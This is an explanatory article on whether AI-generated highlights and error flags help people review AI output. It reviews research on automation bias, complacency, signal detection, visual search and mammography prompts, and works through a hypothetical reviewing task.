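# Do AI-generated highlights improve human review of AI output? Evidence from research on automation bias and cue reliance

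## What does a highlight do for someone reviewing AI output?

A highlight is a mark that software places on part of a text or image to direct a reviewer's attention, such as a spell-checker's red underline or the box a radiology program draws around a suspicious patch on a scan. Language models now produce answers, translations and code faster than people can check them, so some developers have built tools that mark the passages a reviewer should look at. Reviewers often finish sooner with these marks, but they may not catch more mistakes. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has decades of findings from cockpits and clinics on whether they do.

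The example used throughout is a reviewer who must accept or reject each of 1,000 answers that an AI system wrote to factual questions. One hundred of the answers are wrong, so the error prevalence (the share of reviewed items that are wrong) is 10%. The reviewer can look things up, does not know how many errors to expect, and sees highlights that a separate program has added to some passages. The numbers are hypothetical, though some are close to measured values.

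### Who does the reviewing, and what it costs

Developers use raters' judgments of AI output to train models or measure how well they perform. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and asked them whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Raters working without help in the first round gave the correct label 75.1% of the time. Raters in the second round averaged about 14 ratings an hour, so a single pass over the 1,000 answers would take about 70 hours.

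Specialists cost more. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked AI and human work products against each other, and each comparison took over an hour on average. In January 2026, Mercor, which hires subject experts on contract for AI work, advertised an average rate of $86 an hour and payouts of about $2 million a day (Fortune, 2026). It has since listed $90 and more than $4 million on its site.

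Translators and programmers spend many hours on review. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, estimated that one pass by professional linguists over 10,000 translated segments takes about 3,542 hours, or 21 minutes a segment, and costs $48,920. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code, and those who used AI to help had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. Fact-checkers who compare machine-written summaries with their sources do similar work, as do clinicians who decide whether to accept a program's reading of a scan.

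Besides wages, another reason to help these people is that a rater who accepts a wrong answer adds a wrong label to the data a model learns from. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat good oversight as the first step in training a model that does what its developers intend. They expect overseers to need AI assistance as models grow more capable.

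### Evidence cues, error flags and verdicts

A cue is any signal from an aid about where to look or what to conclude, and a highlight is one kind of cue. Suppose one of the 1,000 answers gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened. Workers began digging that year, but the canal opened in 1869.

An evidence cue shows material relevant to the judgement without stating the judgement. Here the program might display an encyclopedia article next to the answer and highlight the sentence that gives both dates. The reviewer still has to read the sentence, compare it with the answer and notice the mismatch. The highlights in *HoT* (2025) are evidence cues that link the facts in a language model's answer to the passages of the question that support them.

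An error flag marks a possible mistake, such as by underlining "1859" in red. The underline shows the reviewer which four digits to check but provides no evidence to check them against. A verdict, such as the label "Inaccurate", gives the aid's answer to the question the reviewer must decide.

Many products mix the three. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that could show search results, quotations, its reasoning, a judgement and a confidence score, and they varied which of these the raters saw. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* deals with reports that combine visual risk cues with a figure such as "AI content: 87%", which comes close to a verdict. Reviewers can also read a missing flag as a verdict. If a program flags every answer it suspects, a reviewer may assume that an unflagged answer is right, although the program has offered no evidence for that.

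### Measuring the highlights themselves

Suppose the program in the running task puts error flags on 120 of the 1,000 answers. For simplicity, each wrong answer contains one error, and any flag on a wrong answer marks that error.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Highlight recall is the share of real errors that are marked, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Highlight precision is the share of marks that fall on real errors, here 60 out of 120, or 50%.

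These values are realistic for good software. The strongest translation checker that Popov and colleagues tested, which merges the reports of three language models, reached a recall of 60.3% and a precision of 45.8% on English–Russian text. A human expert, scored in the same way against other experts, reached 46.8% and 44.3%. The study treated an error as real only if other experts had marked it, and experts agreed with one another less than half the time, so some of the apparently false flags may have been correct. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who decided what counted as an error. On English–Chinese text, where the reference annotations were much sparser, the same checker's precision was 9.2%.

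Recall and precision suit error flags but fit evidence cues poorly, because a useful evidence cue may confirm that an answer is right. A broader measure is cue validity, which is how often a cue points to what the reviewer needs. If the program highlights a source passage for every one of the 1,000 answers, and 850 of those passages contain the fact that shows whether the answer is right, cue validity is 85%. Researchers measure validity in different ways, so any reported figure should be accompanied by its definition. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), for example, reports whether people found the highlighted spans helpful and, separately, how much those spans overlapped with the ones people chose without seeing the highlights.

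### How reviewers come to lean on the marks

Suppose two equally skilled reviewers judge all 1,000 answers, one without flags and one with them. The first catches 70% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. The second reads the flagged answers closely and skims the rest.

| Answers | Number | Judged correctly without flags | Judged correctly with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flagged | 60 | 42 | 48 |
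| Wrong, not flagged | 40 | 28 | 6 |
| Right, flagged | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Right, not flagged | 840 | 756 | 824 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 914 |

The second reviewer shows automation bias, which means using an aid's output as a substitute for one's own search and checking. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The older definition is more useful for studying highlights because it describes a behaviour (the reviewer stops looking) that researchers can observe separately from its results.

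Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a problem that the reviewer misses because the aid did not flag it. The second reviewer accepts 34 of the 40 unflagged wrong answers. The reviewer without flags also misses 12 of those, so the other 22 are omission errors. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice. The second reviewer rejects 24 right answers that the program flagged, compared with 6 for the reviewer without flags, so 18 are commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that imperfect aids lead to both kinds of error and that both novices and experts show the bias.

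The subtraction in that example requires a group that works without the aid. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than in a control condition with no alert software. This comparison separates the misses due to the software from those that would have happened anyway.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Definitions vary, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, they generally agree that a person is monitoring the system, checks it less often than some proper rate, and performs worse as a result. In the running task, a reviewer who has seen fifty unflagged answers in a row turn out fine might stop opening sources for unflagged answers, even though about one in 22 of them is wrong. Whether this is complacent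 depends on how much harm a missed error could do, so skipping the sources may be sensible for trivia but reckless for drug doses.

Over-reliance, finally, means doing worse with the aid than without it on the items where the aid is wrong, which is how Jain and colleagues measured it. The program in the running task is wrong on 100 answers, the 40 errors it missed and the 60 right answers it flagged. The reviewer without flags judges 82 of these correctly, and the reviewer with flags judges 42. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of mammogram reading in which very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of images correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The gap shows how much bad advice can mislead an expert, but it compares wrong advice with right advice. Measuring over-reliance would also require the radiologists' score with no advice.

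It is harder to say when an aid is wrong if it gives evidence cues. Jain and colleagues sorted their items by the assistant's overall judgement, even in conditions where raters never saw it. They acknowledge that the evidence behind a wrong judgement may still have been sound.

### Why accuracy can rise while fewer errors are caught

In the table, the reviewer with flags had higher overall accuracy, the usual measure, but caught fewer errors. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers judged correctly, rose from 88.0% to 91.4%. The detection rate, the share of real errors that the reviewer catches (medical papers call this sensitivity), fell from 70% to 54%, so the reviewer with flags missed 46 wrong answers instead of 30.

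Accuracy rose with the flags because right answers outnumbered wrong ones 900 to 100, so a small drop in the rate of mistaken rejections outweighed a large drop in the detection rate. The flags cut mistaken rejections from 90 to 40, but the reviewer also caught 16 fewer errors. A reviewer who accepted every answer unread would score 90.0%, which is higher than the careful reviewer's score without flags. If half the answers had been wrong, the same detection and mistaken-rejection rates would have given an accuracy of 80% without flags and about 75% with them.

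Two further concepts, from signal detection theory, help to separate skill from caution. Imagine that each answer leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion, and that wrong answers on average leave more. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and for right ones, in units of the spread within each group. It captures how well a reviewer separates wrong items from right ones, apart from any leaning towards accepting or rejecting. The decision criterion is how much evidence a reviewer needs before calling an item wrong. Under the usual assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups,

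d′ = z(detection rate) − z(mistaken-rejection rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Without flags, this gives 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. With flags it gives 0.10 − (−1.70), again about 1.8. Taken over the whole batch, then, the flags did nothing for the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong. They made the reviewer slower to reject, and with so few errors in the batch, that was enough to raise accuracy.

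Although the total is unchanged, the second reviewer's d′ is only about 1.1 among the flagged answers and about 1.0 among the unflagged ones, while the reviewer without flags would score 1.8 in either group. The second reviewer has given up a good deal of independent judgement, and the information in the flags makes up for it here but would not if the program were worse.

### Cheaper judgements and better ones

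The cost per judgement is the reviewer's time multiplied by their pay, plus the cost of producing the highlights. Highlights can be cheap to produce. Popov and colleagues put the cost of their strongest checker at $1,720 for 10,000 segments, about 1/28 of the price of an expert pass. Most of the possible saving is therefore in the reviewer's time, which highlights can clearly reduce. In the 2019 experiment on machine-written summaries, checking averaged 178 seconds with highlights and 225 without. In *HoT*, users spent nearly 25% less time on each answer when it had highlights.

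In the running task, a saving of that size would cut the time per answer from four minutes to three. At $90 an hour, the cost of 1,000 judgements would fall by a quarter, from $6,000 without flags to $4,500 with them. But the reviewer with flags also catches fewer errors, so 16 more wrong answers get through, and the cost per caught error falls only from about $86 to $83. A manager who tracked only hours and overall accuracy would see both improve.

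A highlight can save time because it helps the reviewer find the fact that settles a question, or because the reviewer gives up searching. Review time falls in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the detection rate and d′. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) found that machine highlights sped up some paid crowd work without significantly improving its accuracy. When do highlights save time without improving accuracy, and can older research on automated aids predict it?

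## What did research on automated decision aids find about over-reliance and vigilance?

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It became a practical problem in chemical plants and power stations because automation changed the operators' job to monitoring. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

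Investigators blamed many aviation accidents on human error, so the industry and its regulators pushed for more cockpit automation. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on experiments conducted with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka asked whether the new aids removed human error or only replaced it with errors of another kind.

### Watching automation that rarely changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure complacency. Forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed low or high throughout for some participants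 and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so a good record cannot fully explain the difference. People seem to have little reason to keep checking an aid that always behaves the same way. The reviewer in the running task would spend nearly 70 hours with a program of steady quality, far longer than anyone spent in this experiment.

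In the same experiments, however, participants whose only task was to monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Most reviewers of AI output also have only one task. The end of this section covers the dispute over whether that protects them.

### Silent aids and wrong instructions

Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people miss events they would otherwise have caught. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button in response to 100 events across the flights. Half of the participants had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. Skitka warned these participants that the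 aid could fail and told them their other instruments were always accurate.

On average, participants with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

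By the overall score, though, the aid was a success. The second row of this table comes from subtracting the first from the totals.

| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row slightly overstates how well both groups did, because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button. Still, these real participants showed the same pattern as in the running task. The group with the aid had a higher total but did far worse on the items where the aid failed.

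The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. When it gave an instruction, it was right 94% of the time, but they put the figure at about 82%. They also showed no sign of using the attention they saved for other work, since their joystick tracking was no better than that of the group without the aid, and they found the work just as hard.

Those participants were students earning course credit who had practised for ten minutes. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots in simulated flights with similar traps and found both kinds of error. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, some remembered confirming cues that had never appeared, which suggests that reviewers' own accounts of what they checked may be unreliable.

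A second study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid did not announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crew members work side by side and may each count on the other, so the result does not directly apply to two reviewers who judge an answer separately. But if both reviewers see the same flags, they have the same reason to skim the unflagged answers, so they are not two independent checks.

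### How attention drifts away from the evidence

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain why people stop checking an aid they know to be imperfect. They attribute both complacency and automation bias to one process, in which people shift attention away from raw data. The raw data are the gauges for a pilot and the sources for a reviewer of AI answers.

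Over-reliance starts when a person has more to attend to than they can comfortably manage. If the aid has usually been right, checking it has usually been wasted effort, so they save attention by checking it less often or checking only some of the relevant information. How much they cut back depends on their trust in the aid and their general attitude towards machines.

Skipping checks usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right. The person then concludes that the checks were unnecessary and skips a few more. This cycle can continue unnoticed for a long time, since performance suffers only when the aid fails. When the person notices a failure, they resume some of the checking.

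Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested parts of this account with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supply, and the operator could verify most diagnoses by checking two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the operator clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers knew exactly which readings each person had looked at, which is rare in this literature. Failures of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of good performance did.

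Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that used the same kind of simulation. In one, 21% of participants acted on a false diagnosis, and in the other 75% did. Most of these people had not looked at the readings they needed. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during training verified its diagnoses least. These errors fit the attentional account well, because the operators could hardly weigh evidence they had never opened.

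A minority, however, opened every necessary reading and still accepted the false diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. Some people notice the contradiction and decide to believe the aid. Others have already accepted the diagnosis and expect the reading to agree with it, so they look at the reading without giving it enough attention to notice that it doesn't.

This could easily happen with the Suez Canal answer. A reviewer who already believes the answer may find "1859" in the highlighted source sentence and move on without noticing that 1859 is the year digging began. Software that logged page views would still record the check as completed.

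### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an alarm can influence people. Compliance is acting as though there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense of the word, is acting as though there is no problem when the alarm is silent.

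The running task allows a rough measure of compliance and reliance. Of the 120 answers that the program would flag, the reviewer rejected 48 (40%) without flags and 72 (60%) with them, an increase that reflects compliance. Among the other 880 answers, acceptance rose from about 87% without flags to 97.5% with them, which reflects reliance. Most of the damage came from reliance, because with flags the reviewer missed 22 more errors among the unflagged answers and caught only six more among the flagged ones.

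False alarms and misses should affect people differently. When an alarm often sounds for nothing, people come to respond slowly or not at all, so compliance falls. Reliance falls when an alarm often misses problems, because people start watching the gauges themselves, and their other tasks suffer. Researchers can see this second effect in eye movements. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured how far pilots of simulated drones depended on an imperfect aid by analysing where they looked.

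Compliance and reliance turned out not to be fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), found that an aid prone to misses mainly reduced reliance, as expected, but that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more. A likely reason is that false alarms are hard to overlook. Each one interrupts people to check something that turns out to be fine, so they come to doubt the aid in general.

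This difference in visibility may be even greater for reviewers of AI output. In a cockpit, a missed fault usually becomes apparent before long. A reviewer who accepts an unflagged wrong answer normally won't find out, but will discover a false flag whenever they check it against a source. Reviewers would then learn from experience to discount the flags, but not to distrust unflagged answers.

### How good does an aid have to be?

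*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid must be before people perform better with it than without it. It fitted a line to 35 data points from 20 studies, each point relating an aid's reliability to the change in performance with the aid. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at a reliability of about 0.70. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 on either side, so the data are consistent with a threshold of 0.60 or 0.80. Reliability affected performance more under heavy workload, when people depended on the aids more.

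A similar calculation is possible for a single experiment, using Skitka's scores. The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event on which it was right, and reduced them by about 0.52 for each event on which it was silent or wrong. If people kept the same habits, the gains and losses would cancel out when the aid failed on about one event in five, a reliability of 80%. That falls inside Wickens and Dixon's interval, though people would probably change their habits if an aid failed that often.

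They might not change them enough. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may go on depending on it below a threshold of around 0.75, where they would do better to ignore it. The same paper gives the threshold as a d′ of 1.35, and the two figures agree for an aid that catches 75% of problems and raises a false alarm on 25% of the other cases:

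d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 0.67 − (−0.67) ≈ 1.35.

The conversion matters because different measures of "reliability" can give very different results when problems are rare. The program in the running task classifies 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, which makes it look 90% reliable, but a program that flagged nothing would score the same. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. d′ is more informative. The program flags 60% of wrong answers and 6.7% of right ones, so its d′ is 0.25 − (−1.50), or about 1.75, which is comfortably above the threshold and close to the reviewer's own 1.8. A team that applied the 70% rule to precision would reject this program, and a team that applied it to overall accuracy would accept almost any program.

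An aid that clears the threshold may still contribute much less than it could. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and indicated how certain it was. The researchers compared the results with several mathematical models of how two sources of information might be combined. The human-machine teams performed poorly, close to the least efficient model, because people gave a good aid too little weight, a problem known as disuse. Pairs of human collaborators combined their judgements much better.

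When two judges make independent mistakes and share how suspicious they are of each item, the square of their best possible combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their individual d′ values. The reviewer and the program in the running task could together reach √(1.8² + 1.75²), or about 2.5, though the real ceiling is somewhat lower because the flags are simple yes-or-no marks. The reviewer with flags stayed at 1.8. Over-reliance and disuse can occur in the same batch, because a reviewer can trust the program too much when it doesn't flag an item and too little when it does. Both errors reduce accuracy.

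### From finding information to choosing an action

Aids also differ in how much of the work they do. A taxonomy that Manzey and colleagues describe as among the most widely recognised divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. The cues in section 1 fit this scheme fairly well. An evidence cue helps a reviewer acquire information, an error flag does some of the analysis, and a verdict nearly makes the decision.

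Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the stages in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine operation and, less consistently, felt less burdened. But they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely where aids moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it grows.

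Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and a second also told them what to do. Either aid helped when it was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, often because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that also recommended an action.

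This gives only limited support to developers who prefer highlights to verdicts, because the life-support experiment had a different result. Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students among manual control and three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary repairs, and the third carried them out once the student agreed. Students performed better and had less workload with more automation, but those who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. Complacency and automation bias appeared to a similar extent with all three aids.

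All three aids began with a diagnosis that the student had to verify by opening the same readings. The later stages may have made so little difference because students were already tempted to skip that check at the first stage. Withholding a recommendation may therefore not help much if the aid has already given a diagnosis. Underlining "1859" comes close to giving one, while highlighting a sentence in a source leaves the comparison to the reviewer.

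### Does over-reliance need a second task?

For years, most human-factors researchers held that automation bias occurs only when other tasks compete for people's attention. Early experiments suggested this, and the single-task result of Parasuraman and colleagues was good evidence for it. If they were right, a reviewer who checks one answer at a time would be at little risk of automation bias.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and found automation bias even when people had only one task. In these cases, people were typically diagnosing a problem instead of monitoring a system, and it was hard to verify whether the aid was right. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the bias depends on cognitive load, the total mental effort the work requires, which can be high because of several easy tasks or a single difficult check.

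This reconciles the conflicting results quite well. In the 1993 simulator, a participant with only the system display to watch could verify the automation at a glance. A doctor checking a drug alert may need to look up the patient's other medicines and how they interact. In a later experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people with decision support did less to verify that prescriptions were safe. When the software was wrong, less verification was associated with more prescribing errors.

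Another result from the same line of work is hard to explain if load drives the bias. Harder prescribing tasks and frequent interruptions should then make the bias worse, but in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* neither affected omission or commission errors. Perhaps checking a prescription was already demanding enough in the easy condition, or perhaps people decide early how much to trust the software and don't change their minds. Correct alerts also greatly reduced prescribing errors, so the bias was a drawback of an aid that worked most of the time. Lyell and Coiera call the literature fragmented and note that few studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

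Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, examined 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. In most of them, people made a decision with a recommendation from an AI system. Far fewer involved watching a control panel, which is less like reviewing AI output. People followed wrong recommendations in many of these settings, including when reading heart traces and judging a defendant's guilt. These results make it unlikely that the bias occurs only when people are also doing a second task.

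The experiments also suggest that people check less when the display makes checking feel unnecessary. In one, 93 participants used an AI dashboard to choose between job candidates. They examined the evidence less when the dashboard condensed it into a single matching score, though their decisions did not get measurably worse. Participants who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. In other experiments, people leaned towards the AI's answer when they had little time for the final decision, and followed wrong advice more often when they saw it before forming their own view, which is when reviewers see most highlights.

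Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one set of experiments on whether to renew teachers' contracts, participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The other two studies, one of which involved 124 police officers, found that people accepted recommendations that fitted their own judgement and resisted those that didn't. The researchers attribute such reliance to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief, while others attribute it to deference to machines. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why people follow advice they claim to distrust, as did a group of radiologists who rated AI advice as poorer in quality but still relied on it.

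Both sides may be right about different reviewers. Someone checking an answer on an unfamiliar subject has no belief to confirm, and may have only the presence or absence of a flag to go on until they open a source. A specialist often has an opinion before noticing a flag, and may then accept the flags that match that opinion and dismiss the rest.

The size of the new literature should not carry too much weight. Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance and left out conference proceedings, where human-computer interaction researchers publish much of their work. The most common measure in their 35 studies was agreement with wrong recommendations, which overstates how many errors the AI caused unless a study also includes people working without it.

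## What happens to search when the cues are often wrong?

Many of the aids in the previous section signaled a fault or gave its cause, whereas a highlight only marks where to look. Fisher and Tan (1987) doubted that highlighting was as useful as designers of computer displays assumed, because people sometimes took longer to find an item with highlighting than without it, at least when the screen listed only a few options.

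### Finding the marked item on a screen

Two years later, in *Visual Displays: The Highlighting Paradox*, Fisher and Tan had people find a target in a small array of characters. The highlight sometimes fell on the target and sometimes on something else. The probability that the highlighted item is the target is called highlighting validity. *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment* (Johnson, Liao and Tse, 2003) summarises the results: whether highlighting helped depended on its type, its validity and how often people looked at the highlighted item first.

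If v is the validity, the average search time is a mixture of two kinds of trial:

average time = v × (time when the highlight is valid) + (1 − v) × (time when it is invalid).

Suppose the reviewer in the running task wants the year the Suez Canal opened. The source has 20 passages, each takes three seconds to read, and only one gives the year. Without a highlight, the reviewer reads 10.5 passages on average, which takes 31.5 seconds. If the program highlights one passage, the reviewer always starts there. A valid highlight cuts the search to three seconds. An invalid one raises it to an average of 33, because the reviewer spends three seconds on the wrong passage and then needs an average of ten more passages. At 80% validity, the average search takes 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 33 = 9 seconds. At 20% validity, it takes 27 seconds, so even a highlight that is usually wrong saves 4.5 seconds on average.

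The time saving disappears if the reviewer doesn't trust the highlight. A reviewer who leaves the marked passage until last needs 60 seconds when it is the right one and 30 when it isn't. A reviewer who starts with the marked passage half the time and leaves it until last the other half averages 31.5 seconds, the same as with no highlight, however often the highlight is right. A reviewer who leaves it until last more than half the time is slower with good highlights than with none.

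In *Fast Learning in a Simple Probabilistic Visual Environment*, Tamborello and Byrne showed people a row of five digits and asked them to press the key for the only one below five. When a red digit was always the target, people took about 600 milliseconds to respond, while a computer model of someone who went straight to the red digit needed about 300. Tamborello and Byrne wondered whether people were slower because they avoided the red digit as often as they used it.

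With long menus, a designer must also choose how many options to highlight. Highlighting more options makes the target more likely to be highlighted, but leaves the user more highlighted options to search. *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays* (Fisher, Coury and colleagues, 1989) presents a mathematical model for finding the best set to highlight. The model's predictions broadly matched the search times in an experiment. Developers of error flags face a similar trade-off between recall and precision.

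Several studies found that wrong highlights did little harm. In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues (1991) tested valid, invalid and no highlighting on two realistic Space Shuttle displays. On the original, poorly formatted screens, valid highlights sped up search and invalid ones did not slow it. On redesigned versions, neither had a reliable effect, which suggests that highlighting adds little when the layout is already clear. Johnson and colleagues randomly brightened about half the aircraft symbols on a cockpit display and found no change in how quickly people located the target. But they tested only eight students, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

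People can also learn how far to trust a highlight. Partway through a second experiment with 109 students, Tamborello and Byrne changed without warning how often the highlight was right, in some cases from 84% to 16%. The students adjusted quickly, and those who had spent longer with the old rate adjusted just as well. But they had to find the target to finish each trial, so they always learned whether the red digit had been right, while a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer gets no such feedback.

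These tasks also had a target on every trial, so a bad highlight mostly slowed the search. In the running task, most answers contain no error, and the reviewer can stop at any time. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) gives the standard formulas for one-by-one search. Finding a target among N items takes a + tN/2 on average, where t is the time to inspect an item and a is the time to confirm and respond. Establishing that there is no target takes a + tN, because the searcher has to inspect every item. Reviewers therefore spend most of their search time on answers with no error. Stopping early saves the most time on those answers, but a reviewer who stops early also misses any error in the part they skip.

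### Prompts on mammograms

Radiology offers much better evidence about misses. In breast screening, a reader examines mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas with prompts, much as error flags mark possible errors in AI output.

Zheng (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, varied the quality of the prompts. Seven radiologists read 120 cases containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of tiny calcium deposits. They read the cases once without prompts and also under four prompting conditions, in which the prompts marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

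The best prompts, which detected 90% of abnormalities with 0.5 false marks, significantly improved the radiologists' performance. Their performance declined as the prompts became less accurate. They also missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas when the prompts detected fewer abnormalities or included more false marks.

Prompts can be useful even when they are often wrong. If each abnormality is counted once, about 45% of the marks were correct in the best condition and about 10% in the worst. The program in the running task has 50% precision, similar to the best prompts, but its 60% recall is closer to that of the poor prompts.

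Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) looked more closely at the unmarked areas in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*. One radiologist ignored every marked region and searched only the rest of the image. This reader found between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, depending on the marks, but 76% of abnormalities when the images had no marks. Raising the number of false marks from 0.5 to 2 per image made the reader's search of unmarked areas worse. The reader was not relying on the marks to find anything, so their presence alone seems to have disrupted the search.

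Results from one reader cannot show how large the effect is in radiologists generally, or whether most of them have it. The statistical tests show only that the difference is unlikely to be chance variation for this person on these images. The comparison may also exaggerate the harm. If the 76% covers all the abnormalities, it includes easy ones that the software would have marked, whereas the unmarked ones may have been harder for anyone to see. The next section uses these figures to estimate when prompts break even, so that estimate is subject to the same uncertainty.

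*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) accounts for case difficulty by comparing readers on the same cancers. The researchers chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and included an unusually large number on which the software had failed. It had marked ten cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11 and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers who saw the software's marks recalled an average of 52% of the cancers. Because this was so low, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks, and they recalled 68%.

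| Type of case | Cases | Correct with prompts | Correct without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap between readers with and without prompts was largest on the cancers with no marks. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. When the researchers excluded those six, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without prompts recalled 54%.

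The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The first group had twelve radiologists and the second had six, with similar years of experience. As the top row of the table shows, the group with prompts did nine percentage points worse even on correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it arose because those readers were weaker or more cautious, the same cause could explain nine points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, leaving about 16 due to the missing marks.

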